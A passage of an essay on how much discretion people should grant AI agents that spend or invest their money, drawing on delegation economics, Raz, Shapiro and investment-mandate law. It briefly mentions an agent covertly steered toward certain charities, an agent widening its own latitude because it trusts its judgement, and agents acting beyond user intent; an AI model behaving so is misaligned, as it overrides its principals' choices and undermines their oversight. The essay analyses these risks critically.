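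Common knowledge of these intentions is harder to secure. The agent can read everything the donor typed, but she sees only what it chose to write, so she can't tell whether the system prompt told it to steer donors towards particular charities. If the prompt did, she is mistaken about what they are doing together. A person can hide a motive too, so AI agents could still meet the condition, but she has fewer ways to check an agent's motives than a friend's. Gilbert's requirement that the parties owe each other something would remain an obstacle even if the agent hid nothing.

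If the agent meets Bratman's conditions, or comes near enough, the donor's position changes. She now intends to give to the night nurses in particular, and her instruction to send the £5,000 leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. If a friend asks why she gave to them, she can talk about her father, whereas the donor who came home to find she had given to eye clinics could only have said that she didn't know she had. The agent may have suggested every word of the aim, and its training may have influenced which aims it suggested, but on Kant's view only she could make the aim hers, which she did by agreeing to it.

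## How much discretion a principal has reason to grant

A donor who delegates so that she can go to work won't always be there to work out her aim in conversation with the agent, so she has to decide how much to leave to it while she is away. Economists usually trace their theory of this choice to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis in the late 1970s, as *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) notes. In Holmström's problem, the agent knows something the principal doesn't and wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to choose otherwise, so she can only decide in advance which choices to allow.

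### An agent that is too generous

Suppose the donor has chosen the hospice and wants to cover exactly its shortfall this winter. The shortfall is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £5,000, and only the agent will see the accounts. The agent always wants to pay £500 more than the hospice needs.

Let θ be the shortfall as a fraction of £5,000, so θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best payment is θ, but the agent wants to pay θ + b, where the bias b is 0.1. The loss is the squared distance between the payment and θ, so missing by £1,000 is four times as bad as missing by £500. Holmström, and later Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano, used squared losses.

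If the donor fixes the payment in advance, the best amount is £2,500, the average shortfall. Her expected loss is then the integral of (θ − ½)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the agent choose freely, it always overpays by b, so her loss is b², or 0.010.

She can also tell the agent to pay what is needed up to a cap, c. The agent then pays θ + b while θ is below c − b, and pays c whenever θ is higher. So she loses b² over a stretch of length c − b, and (c − θ)² over the rest:

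L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)². It is zero at c = 1 − b, which is the best cap. Putting that into the formula gives

L(1 − b) = b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

This holds for b up to ½. At b = ½ the cap has fallen to £2,500 and the agent wants to exceed it whatever the shortfall, so the cap has the same effect as the fixed order.

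| Agent's excess | Fixed order of £2,500 | Free choice | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 (b = 0.1) | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087, with a cap of £4,500 |
| £2,000 (b = 0.4) | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075, with a cap of £3,000 |

With a small bias, free choice is far better than a fixed order, and the cap reduces the loss by another 13%. With a large bias, the loss from free choice is nearly twice that from a fixed order, while the loss under the cap is about 10% lower than under the fixed order. The cap beats both for any bias b between 0 and ½. It helps most when free choice and a fixed order are equally bad, at a b of about 0.29, where it lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.051.

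For example, the agent that overpays by £2,000 reaches the £3,000 cap whenever the shortfall is above £1,000. In those cases the shortfall is between £1,000 and £5,000 and averages £3,000, so the cap is exactly what the donor would pay if she knew only that the agent wanted to pay more. Below the cap, she uses the agent's information and accepts the £2,000 excess, but the agent chooses the amount itself only one time in five.

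The cap works only if she doesn't overrule choices below it. When the agent with the £500 excess pays £3,000, she can work out that the shortfall was £2,500 and may be tempted to claw back the £500. An agent that expected this would pay £3,500 instead, and she could no longer infer the shortfall from the payment. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied principals who can only partly commit to leaving the agent's choices alone. They found that for small biases, it is optimal to let the agent choose freely below a threshold, whatever the distribution of the state, provided it is smooth. Handing over the decision entirely can be best only if the principal can barely commit to anything.

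The principal could instead decide the payment herself after the agent reports the shortfall. If she took the report at face value, an agent that wanted a bigger payment would overstate the shortfall by £500. She would correct for that, the agent would adjust its report in response, and most of the information would be lost. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information the agent can still convey. With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the shortfall is below or above £1,500. She would then pay £750 or £3,250 and lose 0.031 on average, three times her loss when the agent chooses freely. With b = 0.4, the agent can credibly tell her nothing.

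Keeping a veto may not help much either. Wouter Dessein compared full delegation with an arrangement in which the agent proposes and the principal accepts or falls back on a default. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), he found full delegation better unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

These results depend on the agent slanting its reports to get the payment it wants. A language model that is too generous with money may still report a set of accounts accurately. If so, the donor can ask it for the figure and decide for herself, losing only the time this takes. She therefore has reason to check whether her agent's bias affects its reports as well as its actions, which she can do by comparing a few reports with the documents.

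### Other kinds of limit

Governments and firms use caps widely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff bindings, and clients do something similar when they set risk limits for investment managers or spending limits for AI agents. But the best rule depends on which states are likely. Jia confirms that a cap is optimal when the state is uniform and b = 0.1, then changes only the distribution. In the donor's terms, suppose the shortfall is equally likely to be £2,000 or £4,500, and she allows only those two payments. If the shortfall is £2,000, the agent would like to pay £2,500, but it pays £2,000 because that is closer to £2,500 than £4,500 is. If the shortfall is £4,500, it pays £4,500. A cap can't achieve this, because any cap high enough to allow £4,500 also lets the agent pay £2,500 when the shortfall is £2,000.

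The donor may not know which shortfalls are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows only the range of possible states and judges each rule by its worst case. For b up to ½, no fixed set of permitted actions guarantees a loss below b², so by this measure a cap is no better than free choice. But a cap of 1 − b never misses by more than b in any state, whereas free choice always misses by b. The donor therefore loses nothing by setting this cap, provided that £5,000 is the most the hospice could need.

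He and colleagues find that the principal can do better by drawing some of the limits at random. The agent may always pay a default amount and may never pay slightly more than that. It may also be allowed a range of larger payments, whose ends she draws by lot. For b = 0.4, their formula gives a default of about £1,780 and rules out payments above that up to at least £2,220. The worst-case loss falls from 0.160 to 0.126. This gap stops the agent from adding a little to the default every time, because leaving the default is worthwhile only when the agent wants to pay much more. They compare the rule to that of a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range for an exceptional candidate. Few donors will draw their own instructions by lot, and the guarantee depends on the lottery, but a donor can easily write "pay £1,500 unless there is a strong case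 for at least £2,500."

A limit on the total can also work where separate limits fail. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example with two decisions in which, once the bias reaches ½, separate limits would leave the agent no discretion and a single budget is optimal. Suppose two hospices each have a shortfall of up to £5,000, and the agent wants to overpay each by £2,500. Separate caps reduce to a fixed £2,500 each. If the donor instead allows £5,000 in total, the agent has to pay less than it wants to, and with squared losses it cuts both payments by the same amount. Shortfalls of £4,000 and £1,000 are then met exactly. For shortfalls of £4,000 and £3,000, the agent pays £3,000 and £2,000, which is too little, but the difference between the payments is right. On average, the budget halves the donor's loss compared with fixed payments.

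The budget works because the agent is equally generous to both hospices, so its excess generosity cancels out when they compete for the same money. A budget does not correct an agent that favours one of them. The shopping agents that preferred products in the top row would have kept that preference under any budget.

### When the principal has no best action

In the model, b is the distance between the payment the agent wants and the payment that is best for the donor. She had a best payment because she had already decided to cover the hospice's shortfall. Under "do some good with it", she may not have ranked restoring people's sight against saving a child's life, and she might not be able to rank them even after an hour's thought. She then has no best choice to compare with the gift to the eye clinics, so b is undefined.

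An economist might treat a donor's indecision between charities as ordinary uncertainty about her preference. In one model of delegation, the optimal rule stays optimal even when the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias. But bias is measured from the principal's preference, so the model assumes she has one. It applies if an evening's reading would show the donor that she prefers the hospice, because she had a preference she didn't yet know, but not if her answer would depend on which charity she read about first, because then she had no preference for the agent to stray from.

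The principal's best action could instead be defined as whatever she would approve of afterwards. That definition always yields an answer, but it would let an agent reduce its bias by writing a more persuasive report. If the agent paid the same charity and the report left her happier about it, the agent would count as a better one.

The donor can still have good reason to limit an agent whose bias she can't define. A £5,000 limit keeps the agent from spending her rent money, and a rule against paying campaigns keeps the money within charity. She settled those matters before she delegated, so an agent's errors about them can be measured. The economics doesn't determine how wide a range of causes she should allow.

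### Approval without control

If a principal isn't sure how far to trust the agent, she may approve every payment herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

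In the model, the principal and the agent each try to find out how good the possible projects are. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite, which may mean overruling the agent. If only the agent succeeds, it proposes its own favourite, and she accepts because some of the other projects are so bad that choosing without information would be worse.

Suppose the donor has a 10% chance of learning enough to choose for herself, the agent has a 90% chance, and the agent's favourite is also hers 60% of the time. She makes an informed choice in 10% of cases and accepts the agent's proposal in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The agent therefore determines almost nine in ten of the payments, although she approves every one. She gets her favourite about 59% of the time, compared with 55% if she gave up her right to overrule the agent and only told it what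 she learned. With so little information, her right to overrule the agent raises her chance of getting her favourite by about four percentage points. If she kept that right and read enough to be informed half the time, she would get her favourite 77% of the time.

Aghion and Tirole do see a reason for a principal to give up formal authority. A human agent has more incentive to look for good projects if he knows the principal can't overrule him. The prospect of being overruled probably doesn't make AI agents search less thoroughly, so this reason mostly disappears for them. The other pressures in the model remain. A principal with too many decisions, or too little time for each, ends up endorsing proposals she would have rejected if she had known more.

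A principal also has more control if she gets involved early. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is written. The donor is in the same position by the time the agent presents a tidy case for the eye charity. She would have had more control if she had asked after ten minutes which causes the agent was leaving out. Park applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers, and concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though the managers still give final approval.

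A principal can use her approval record as a rough check on her own judgment. If she has approved forty proposals out of forty, either the agent is very good or she is not really deciding. She can find out which by researching a proposal herself before she reads the agent's case for it.

### Trust that an instruction shows

The agent also has to decide how much discretion to take when the donor's instruction doesn't specify it. Scott Shapiro's *Legality* (2011), which builds a theory of law on Bratman's account of planning, proposes an answer for judges and officials. People make plans partly because they trust some people more than others. A client who trusts a builder may say "make it nice" instead of writing down every measurement. So, Shapiro argues, the discretion a person takes in interpreting a plan should match the trust its makers showed in that person when they made it.

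Shapiro argues that interpreters should not go by how much trust people actually deserve, because a plan is supposed to settle such questions. If a constitution divides power among officials because its makers distrusted them all, an official who reads his powers broadly because he considers himself trustworthy is reopening a question the constitution was meant to settle. An AI agent that takes extra latitude because it rates its own judgement highly would be doing the same thing.

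The proposal often gives sensible results for the donor's instructions. If she names three charities, sets a limit for each and asks for receipts, her agent should not decide that a fourth would serve her purpose better and pay it. If she writes "you know what I like, surprise me", it may choose more freely. But a short instruction is poor evidence of trust, because people also write short instructions when they are in a hurry. The access she gives is also weak evidence, since she may have connected her whole bank account only because the app offered no smaller option. Shapiro was thinking of constitutions and statutes, whose makers, unlike the donor, usually argue over how much power to give each official.

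A principal can also trust an agent more than it deserves. Shapiro's argument implies that the agent shouldn't widen its own discretion, but it doesn't rule out giving some back. For example, an agent that picks different charities when they are listed in a different order could tell the principal about this and ask her to choose.

### Deferring well and deciding for oneself

An agent's greater knowledge gives the donor some reason to accept its choice. Joseph Raz's theory of authority makes this reason more exact and also gives a reason against. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz starts from the question of how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out his two conditions for justified authority. Under the *normal justification thesis*, the person would act better on reasons that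 already apply to her by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the *independence condition*, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for herself.

Raz was writing about authorities that can impose duties, such as governments, and an AI agent has no right to command anybody. The donor can still use Raz's conditions to decide when to accept the agent's choice without working through the question again. The conditions also restrict the agent, because Raz holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. If the agent chooses according to what its developer would like, the donor has no grounds to expect that deferring to it will help her better follow her own reasons.

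In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatables but wants the club to run well should follow the rule. She doesn't need to weigh the reasons for and against the toys, because the board has already done so, and in Raz's view its ruling replaces those reasons in her deliberation. If deciding about the toys were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the independence condition might fail, and the board's good judgment would then not be enough to give its rule authority over her.

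When the donor asks for the cheapest transfer, both conditions are easy to meet, because the agent can compare fees better than she can and it doesn't matter whether she compares them herself. "Pick the best malaria charity" probably meets them too, if the agent's ranking tracks deaths prevented and she would otherwise be swayed by a glossy brochure. Choosing the cause is different, because she may have reason to decide that for herself. If her father died on a hospital ward and she wants the gift to be a response to his death, an agent might find a better use for the money and still deprive her of that decision.

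The conditions don't always favour deciding for oneself, even about causes. Someone who gives £10 at the supermarket till may not care who picks the charity. A donor who insists on choosing for herself may never get round to it, in which case the agent's choice should be compared with leaving £5,000 in a current account for another three years. But she can also have the agent research the question and then decide herself. This gives her much of the benefit of its knowledge without deferring to it, so the case for deferring is weaker than it would be if her only alternative were an unaided guess.

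Placani objects that a person may have no way to weigh the two conditions against each other. A donor might save more lives by letting an agent choose, but making her own choice might mean a great deal to her, and there may be no common measure of which matters more. She then can't know whether she ought to defer. This is a serious objection to Raz's theory, which requires people to be able to tell whether an authority is legitimate. It is less of a problem for a donor who has to act either way. When she can't tell, she may reasonably keep the decision, because she can hand it over later but can't always take it back.

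The philosopher Travis Quigley argues that people will probably do better if they obey the state out of habit, while staying ready to break the habit, than if they set aside their own reasons whenever it issues a directive. A donor with such a habit would approve the agent's proposals without reworking them, but stop when something looked wrong, such as a charity that makes patients attend a religious service. Whether this beats full deference depends on what makes her stop. She catches real mistakes if she stops only for problems like that, but if she also stops whenever a charity has an ugly website, she brings back the weakness she delegated to avoid.

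Raz's conditions apply even when the donor has not settled on an end, which leaves the economists' model with nothing to measure. The normal justification thesis requires only that she have reasons, and on Raz's view people can have reasons they have not yet recognised or turned into goals. An agent could therefore help her act better on her reasons, for example by pointing out that the £5,000 would do almost nothing for one cause and a great deal for another. But if her reasons favour both the eye clinics and the hospice, and neither over the other, then no choice between them conforms better to her reasons, however much the agent knows. Deferring would save her only time, and unless she is very busy, any value she places on choosing for herself outweighs that.

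## Discretionary investment mandates as a precedent

A saver who hands her money to an investment manager has much the same problem as the donor. She wants someone more knowledgeable to choose for her, and she can't watch every choice. Finance usually handles this with a mandate, a recorded grant of discretion that states its purpose and limits. Clients, regulators and courts have applied mandates for decades, often after somebody felt let down, so a principal who wants to limit an AI agent can learn from what went wrong.

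### Execution, advice and discretion

*Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called MiFID II, is the European Union's main law on investment services. It distinguishes three services a firm can provide to a client. The firm executes orders when it buys or sells on the client's behalf. It gives investment advice when it recommends particular transactions to her personally and leaves her to decide. It manages a portfolio when it invests under her mandate "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". The donor's instructions divide in the same way. "Pay £50 a month to the hospice" is an instruction to execute, an agent that lists three charities and waits is advising, and "research this and decide" is a discretionary mandate that specifies almost nothing.

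Article 25 of MiFID II, published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, requires a firm to find out more about a client the more it decides for her. A firm that advises a client or manages her investments must ask about her knowledge and experience, her finances (including how much she could afford to lose), and her objectives (including how much risk she will tolerate). A firm that only carries out orders normally asks whether she understands the product and warns her if she doesn't seem to. It can skip that question for simple products, such as listed shares, if the order was her idea and it has told her it isn't checking her understanding.

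A client may refuse to answer a firm's questions. If she only wants an order carried out, the firm can warn her and go ahead. If she wants advice or management, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which fills in the details of MiFID II, bars the firm from recommending anything. Consumer AI agents often work the other way, getting more discretion when the user tells them less. The donor gave her agent the widest discretion by typing the fewest words, and it did not have to ask her anything before using her money.

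FINRA, which supervises American brokers, limits their discretion in *3260. Discretionary Accounts*. A broker needs the customer's written authorization before choosing the security or the amount. The broker's firm must also accept the account in writing, approve each discretionary order promptly and review the account often for excessive trading, since a broker who earns commission on every trade has a reason to trade too much. The rule makes an exception when the customer orders a definite amount of a named security and leaves only the price or timing to the broker. Even this narrow discretion normally ends with the business day.

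It would be useful for an AI agent's discretion to expire at the end of the day. Otherwise, a donor who tells an always-on agent in March to pay the hospice "whenever suits" might find it still deciding when to pay in November, long after she has forgotten the instruction.

### What a mandate contains

Take a teacher with £100,000 to invest for ten years or so. Her mandate might look like this.

| Clause | What it might contain | What it does |
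|---|---|---|
| Objective | Long-term growth at moderate risk | Tells the manager what the money is for |
| Benchmark | 60% in a share index, 40% in a bond index | Gives a yardstick, and a position to hold when he has no opinion |
| Asset ranges | Shares 50–70%, bonds 30–50% | Limits how far he can back his opinions |
| Risk limit | Tracking error of at most 2% a year | Limits how far results should stray from the benchmark |
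| Exclusions | No tobacco companies, no borrowing | Rules out choices she would reject whatever they earned |
| Reporting | A statement every quarter, and a notice after a large fall | Lets her find out what he has done |
| Review | A yearly meeting, and 30 days' notice to end the mandate | Lets her change her mind |

European law requires much of this. Under the Delegated Regulation, a firm must tell the client the objectives it will pursue, the level of risk, any constraints on its discretion, the kinds of investment it may buy and any benchmark it will use. Article 25 also requires a record of the agreed terms and regular reports.

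English law also requires a document about purpose when the money belongs to a trust. Agency agreements generally don't have to be in writing, according to the official notes to the *Trustee Act 2000* (2000), but section 15 makes an exception for managing trust assets. That section, in *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians* (2001), bars trustees from appointing a manager until they have prepared a policy statement with guidance on how to do the job. The manager must agree to comply with the statement and any later version.

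Section 22 then requires the trustees to keep the arrangement under review, consider whether the statement needs revising, and intervene if they see a need. The statement is therefore a partial plan in Bratman's sense, which the trustees can make more specific as they learn what they want.

American law long forbade trustees to delegate investment decisions. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, reversed that rule in the 1990s. The Rhode Island Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions*, the state's version of section 9, requires a trustee to take care in choosing the agent, setting the scope of the delegation and reviewing the agent's work. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. Under *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109* (1995), Colorado's version, a trustee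 who takes this care is not liable for the agent's decisions. This is fair to the beneficiaries because the agent has its own duty to the trust.

In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says that an adviser to any client must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", a phrase it borrows from the legal scholar Arthur Laby. Kant would have doubted that a regulator can make anyone adopt an end, but in practice the SEC asks for conduct that a regulator can check, such as a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, advice in the client's interest, and disclosure of anything that might bias that advice.

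An adviser has a duty to find out more about the client when the mandate is more open. An adviser who runs a bond portfolio for a large institution needs to know what the institution wants from its bonds, but not from its other investments. An adviser who plans a private client's finances has to ask about her income, debts, existing investments, insurance and goals, and generally has to ask again if she retires or marries.

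A client can't waive her adviser's fiduciary duty. They can agree on almost any scope for the relationship, but the SEC considers it inconsistent with the law for a contract to say that the adviser won't act as a fiduciary or that the client waives all conflicts of interest, however sophisticated she is. It quotes the Restatement's explanation that someone who signs a sweeping release probably can't foresee how the agent might exploit it, whereas someone who consents to a specific transaction can judge the risk. So an American investment adviser told to "do what you like with it" must still act in the client's interest.

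### Notice when the portfolio falls

Besides sending quarterly statements, European firms must tell a client when her portfolio has fallen 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The Delegated Regulation requires the manager to do this by the end of the business day on which the threshold is crossed (ESMA, 2016). A client who began the quarter with £100,000 would hear from her manager at £90,000 and again at £80,000. The two cannot agree to use a higher threshold (ESMA, 2017), although under MiFID II professional clients get these reports only if they ask for them.

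The rule can miss gradual losses because the count starts again each quarter. A portfolio that lost 9% in each of four quarters would be down about 31% after a year (0.91⁴ ≈ 0.69) without triggering a notice. The quarterly statements would show the losses, but she would have to read them and work out the total herself.

Britain inherited the rule from the EU and has since repealed it. The wealth manager Stonehage Fleming told its clients in its *Client Reporting Update* (2025) that a 2022 regulation had removed the duty to notify them. One argument against such notices is that they arrive on the worst day of a crash and may frighten clients into selling at the bottom. The trigger is useful only if the client is likely to respond sensibly to the notice.

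### How far a range lets a manager go

The manager's freedom under the teacher's mandate can be put into numbers. Suppose that the yearly return on shares has a volatility (a standard deviation) of 16%, that the figure for bonds is 6%, and that the correlation between them is 0.2. The manager likes shares and goes to the top of his range, 70%. He then holds 10 points more in shares than the benchmark and 10 points less in bonds, so each year his result differs from the benchmark's by 0.10 × (return on shares − return on bonds). The volatility of that gap is the tracking error:

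0.10 × √(0.16² + 0.06² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.16 × 0.06) = 0.10 × 0.159, or about 1.6%.

If returns follow a normal distribution, his return should be within roughly 3.2 points of the benchmark's in 19 years out of 20. Every point he moves away from 60% adds about 0.16% of tracking error. The mandate's 2% limit would let him move 12.6 points, so he would reach the edge of the range first. If the limit were 1%, he could move only 6.3 points, which would keep shares between about 54% and 66% even if the range clause allowed more.

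A mandate needs both a range for shares and a limit on tracking error, because the range doesn't control which shares the manager buys. Suppose he keeps exactly 60% of the portfolio in shares, the middle of his range, but puts that 60% into one company. If the company's shares have a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.5 with the index, which has a volatility of 16%, his tracking error is 0.6 × √(0.40² + 0.16² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.16), or about 21%.

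Tracking error measures distance from the benchmark, though, and the benchmark can lose money too. If shares fall 40% and bonds stay flat, a manager who copies the benchmark exactly loses 24% with no tracking error, and one who moved to 70% shares loses 28%. The teacher's choice of benchmark accounts for 24 points of the second manager's loss, and his discretion accounts for four. She made the most important decision herself when she signed the mandate, whereas the donor's instruction to "research this and decide" left that decision to the agent.

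### Bad trades, breaches and portfolios that miss the point

The manager can disappoint the teacher in several ways, and her returns don't reliably show which one has happened. Suppose he puts 3% of her money into a retailer whose accounts turn out to be false, and she loses £3,000. The mandate allowed the purchase, so it counts as hers, just as Ludwig's investor owns trades he never specifically intended. She has a complaint only if the manager was careless, for example if he didn't look into the company before buying. The SEC expects an adviser to make a reasonable investigation.

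Now suppose he puts 80% in shares, and shares gain 25% while bonds gain 3%. She earns 20.6%, when the most he could have earned her within the range was 18.4%, so the breach has made her an extra £2,200. She may well keep it and say nothing. But he had no authority to take the extra risk, and if shares had fallen 25% instead, the breach would have cost her £2,800. Her silence might also lead him to think the 70% limit is only advice.

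Price changes can push a portfolio outside its permitted range without any decision by the manager. If the manager holds 68% in shares and the rest in bonds, and shares rise 15% while bonds stay flat, shares will make up 71% of the portfolio. A sensible mandate therefore gives the manager some time to get back inside the range and doesn't treat this drift like a deliberate bet.

In the third case, the manager keeps within every limit but defeats part of the teacher's purpose. She told him at their first meeting that she would need £30,000 in September for her daughter's university fees. He holds 60% in shares and 40% in a bond fund, with a tracking error close to zero, and returns are good. But the bond fund takes a year to repay investors, and shares fall by a third just before September, so she can raise the fees only by selling shares at a low price. Because the mandate didn't record the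 fees, she can't point to a clause he broke and has to argue that the portfolio didn't suit what she had told him.

A client who looked only at returns would sack the manager over the retailer, praise him for the breach and miss the problem with the bond fund until the fees were due. Software that checks an agent's actions against its written limits would catch only the breach. To catch the bond fund, someone has to compare the portfolio with its purpose, which also takes judgement.

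### Unilever and Mercury

The best-known English dispute over an investment mandate was between Unilever's pension fund and Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch bought in 1997. According to the law firm CMS, Mercury was to run a portfolio of British shares and aim to beat a benchmark by 1% over rolling three-year periods, with a downside tolerance of 3% below the benchmark over any four consecutive quarters.

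In 1997 the portfolio Mercury managed for Unilever's pension fund returned 9.9% while the benchmark returned 17.8%, according to PLANSPONSOR, a magazine for pension funds. In the first quarter of 1998 it returned 9.8% against 11.2%. Over the fifteen months, that compounds to about 21% against 31%. Although the fund had made money under Mercury, it moved its money elsewhere and sued for £130 million, complaining that it should have made more.

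Euromoney's *Fund management* reported that neither side disputed the figures when the trial opened in October 2001. Unilever's barrister portrayed the portfolio's manager as a "wild card" who had bet far more heavily than his colleagues on industrial companies and against British banks. Merrill Lynch replied that Unilever had known how its manager worked and should accept some of the responsibility.

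The case depended partly on whether the 3% was a limit or a target. If it was a limit, Mercury's result resembles the breach that made money. CMS reads such figures as targets, not guarantees, so missing one is not a breach of contract, and the client has to prove negligence. CMS takes the test for negligence from cases about surveyors who valued houses badly. The result must fall outside the range that competent managers might have produced, and carelessness must be the cause.

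A rough calculation suggests why Unilever thought it could prove this. If Mercury expected to beat the benchmark by 1% and ran a tracking error of 2%, it would trail the benchmark by more than the 3% tolerance about one year in 44, and a shortfall as large as the one in 1997 would almost never happen. With a tracking error of 6%, a year that bad would happen about one time in 14, but the portfolio would also exceed the tolerance about one year in four. So Mercury either had extraordinarily bad luck or ran a portfolio that was much too risky for its mandate. Neither possibility can be confirmed as carelessness from the figures alone, which is why CMS thinks such claims require an expensive reconstruction of what the manager did and why.

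No judge ever ruled on the question. PLANSPONSOR's *Unilever, Merrill Come to Terms on Landmark Suit* (2001) reported that the parties settled after eight weeks in court. They didn't disclose the sum, though CMS cites reports of more than £70 million. The expected wave of lawsuits never came. CMS knew of only one other pension fund that had recovered anything, also through a settlement.

A precise written mandate can include terms that some of the people it is meant to protect did not knowingly choose. According to Professional Pensions, the High Court heard that Unilever's trustees had not known about a change in the benchmark until it was already part of the contract. The fund later judged Mercury by that benchmark. A donor who approves the list of criteria her agent drafted without reading it could end up in the same position.

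### Software with a mandate

Software has held discretionary mandates for years. An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, typically asks a client online about her age, income, goals and attitude to losses, assigns her a ready-made portfolio, and trades to keep her close to it. People at the firm design the portfolios and the rule that assigns them, so the choice follows the client's answers, and two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. We can't assume that the shopping agents that preferred products in the top row also choose according to what the client tells them.

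Regulators treat automated advisers like other investment managers. The SEC's interpretation applies to them in full, including the duty to act in the client's interest. Under the Delegated Regulation, the firm is responsible for judging what suits the client, and using an automated system doesn't reduce that responsibility.

Language models have far more room to choose, and at least one company has let them trade with real money. In autumn 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a public contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. These results are weak evidence of skill, because trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money can easily produce a yearly volatility of 100%. At that level, returns over 17 days have a standard deviation of about 22%, so Qwen's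 gain was about the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The models were also trading the company's money, so nobody had to consider what would suit a client.

Regulators have mostly extended their existing rules to AI systems. FINRA told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. ESMA said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology but withdrew it in 2025, so American advisers remain under the general duty.

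FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts may be harder to extend to AI agents. It requires the customer to authorize "a stated individual or individuals". FINRA once proposed changing this to a named natural person (a human being), according to its *Regulatory Notice*, but the current rule keeps the older wording. A broker that wanted an AI agent to choose trades would probably have to name an employee and treat the agent as that employee's tool. The firm would still have to approve each order promptly, and if the agent placed thousands of orders a day, the person approving them would have formal authority but hardly any real authority.

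All these rules apply to firms. Suppose the teacher connects her own AI agent to an ordinary brokerage account, through the interface that some brokers offer for customers' software, and types "invest this sensibly". The agent chooses the shares, and the broker carries out the orders in her name. The broker treats this as an execution-only service and, if the shares are listed, may not have to ask her anything. Nobody has asked whether she can afford the losses, nobody has to warn her after a 10% fall, and no manager owes her a duty of care. Unless the company that supplies the agent counts as an adviser, she lacks the protections that European law attaches to discretion because she gave that discretion to an agent outside the firm.

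### Which parts suit other AI agents

A written purpose is the easiest part of a mandate to carry over. The donor could write, "My father died in hospital and wanted to be at home. I want this money to help people near me." This wouldn't specify a charity, but it would guide the agent in cases she hadn't foreseen, just as a note about the university fees would have helped the teacher. It would also give her a basis for complaint. Like the trustees' policy statement, it should be hers to revise, and she should read it before relying on it.

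Ranges transfer too, at least for anything that can be measured in amounts. She could ask for at least half the money to stay in her county and for no charity to receive more than £1,000. For other things she could use exclusions, such as no campaigns and no charity that makes patients attend a service.

Suitability may be the most useful part of the precedent, since it requires an adviser to ask questions before using discretion. The SEC's list of questions for a new client covers her existing investments, and a similar question might have kept one man in Anthropic's trading experiment from ending up with a duplicate snowboard. The donor's agent could ask what she already gives to, what she has promised to others and what she would never support. Those questions would have revealed the nephew's sponsored run.

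Reporting triggers need more adjustment. A notice after the event is useful to an investor because she can usually sell what her manager bought, even if at a loss, but the donor can't sell a gift. For anything she can't undo, the rule for advisers is a better model than the rule for managers. Before the transaction, an adviser has to give a private client a statement of how the recommendation fits her objectives. The agent could make gifts of up to £500 and report them each month, but send the donor such a statement before any larger gift and wait for her answer.

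A numerical benchmark doesn't transfer to charitable giving. No index shows what £5,000 of good giving should have achieved last year, and if the donor chose lives saved per pound as the measure, she would be settling the question she left to the agent. But a benchmark is also a default to hold unless there is a reason to depart from it, and she can supply one. Suppose her default is £1,250 to each of four charities, and the agent gives them £2,000, £1,500, £1,000 and £500. It has moved £1,000 away from the default, or 20% of the money, a percentage that fund managers call active share. She could allow the agent to move 20% without asking and require a reason for anything more. Active share would show how much of the result was the agent's doing, but not whether the agent chose well.

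An AI agent also has no manager who can be sued. European investment firms must show regulators on request that the people who advise clients are competent. American trustees who delegate with care can avoid liability for their agent's decisions because the agent is liable for them. If the donor's software chooses badly, it can't compensate her, and her care in setting it up doesn't transfer responsibility to anyone. Lawmakers could borrow MiFID II's rule that a firm remains "fully and unconditionally responsible" for the actions of its tied agents, who win business or give advice on its behalf. A company that sold AI agents on those terms would be financially responsible for their choices, but a court could hold it liable only if the donor's instruction set a standard the agent could fail to meet.

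The hardest thing to reproduce is the agreement about what the money is for. The teacher and her manager may argue about tobacco shares or how much risk counts as moderate, but both assume she wants a good return for the risk she bears, and he never has to decide what she should do with it. "Pick the best malaria charity" is close to this, because the donor has chosen the cause and the agent can compare results. "Research and decide which charity" is further away, though a written purpose and a few ranges would narrow the gap. A discretionary mandate that said only "do some good with it" would have an empty objective clause, and a careful manager would ask the client to fill it in before buying anything.

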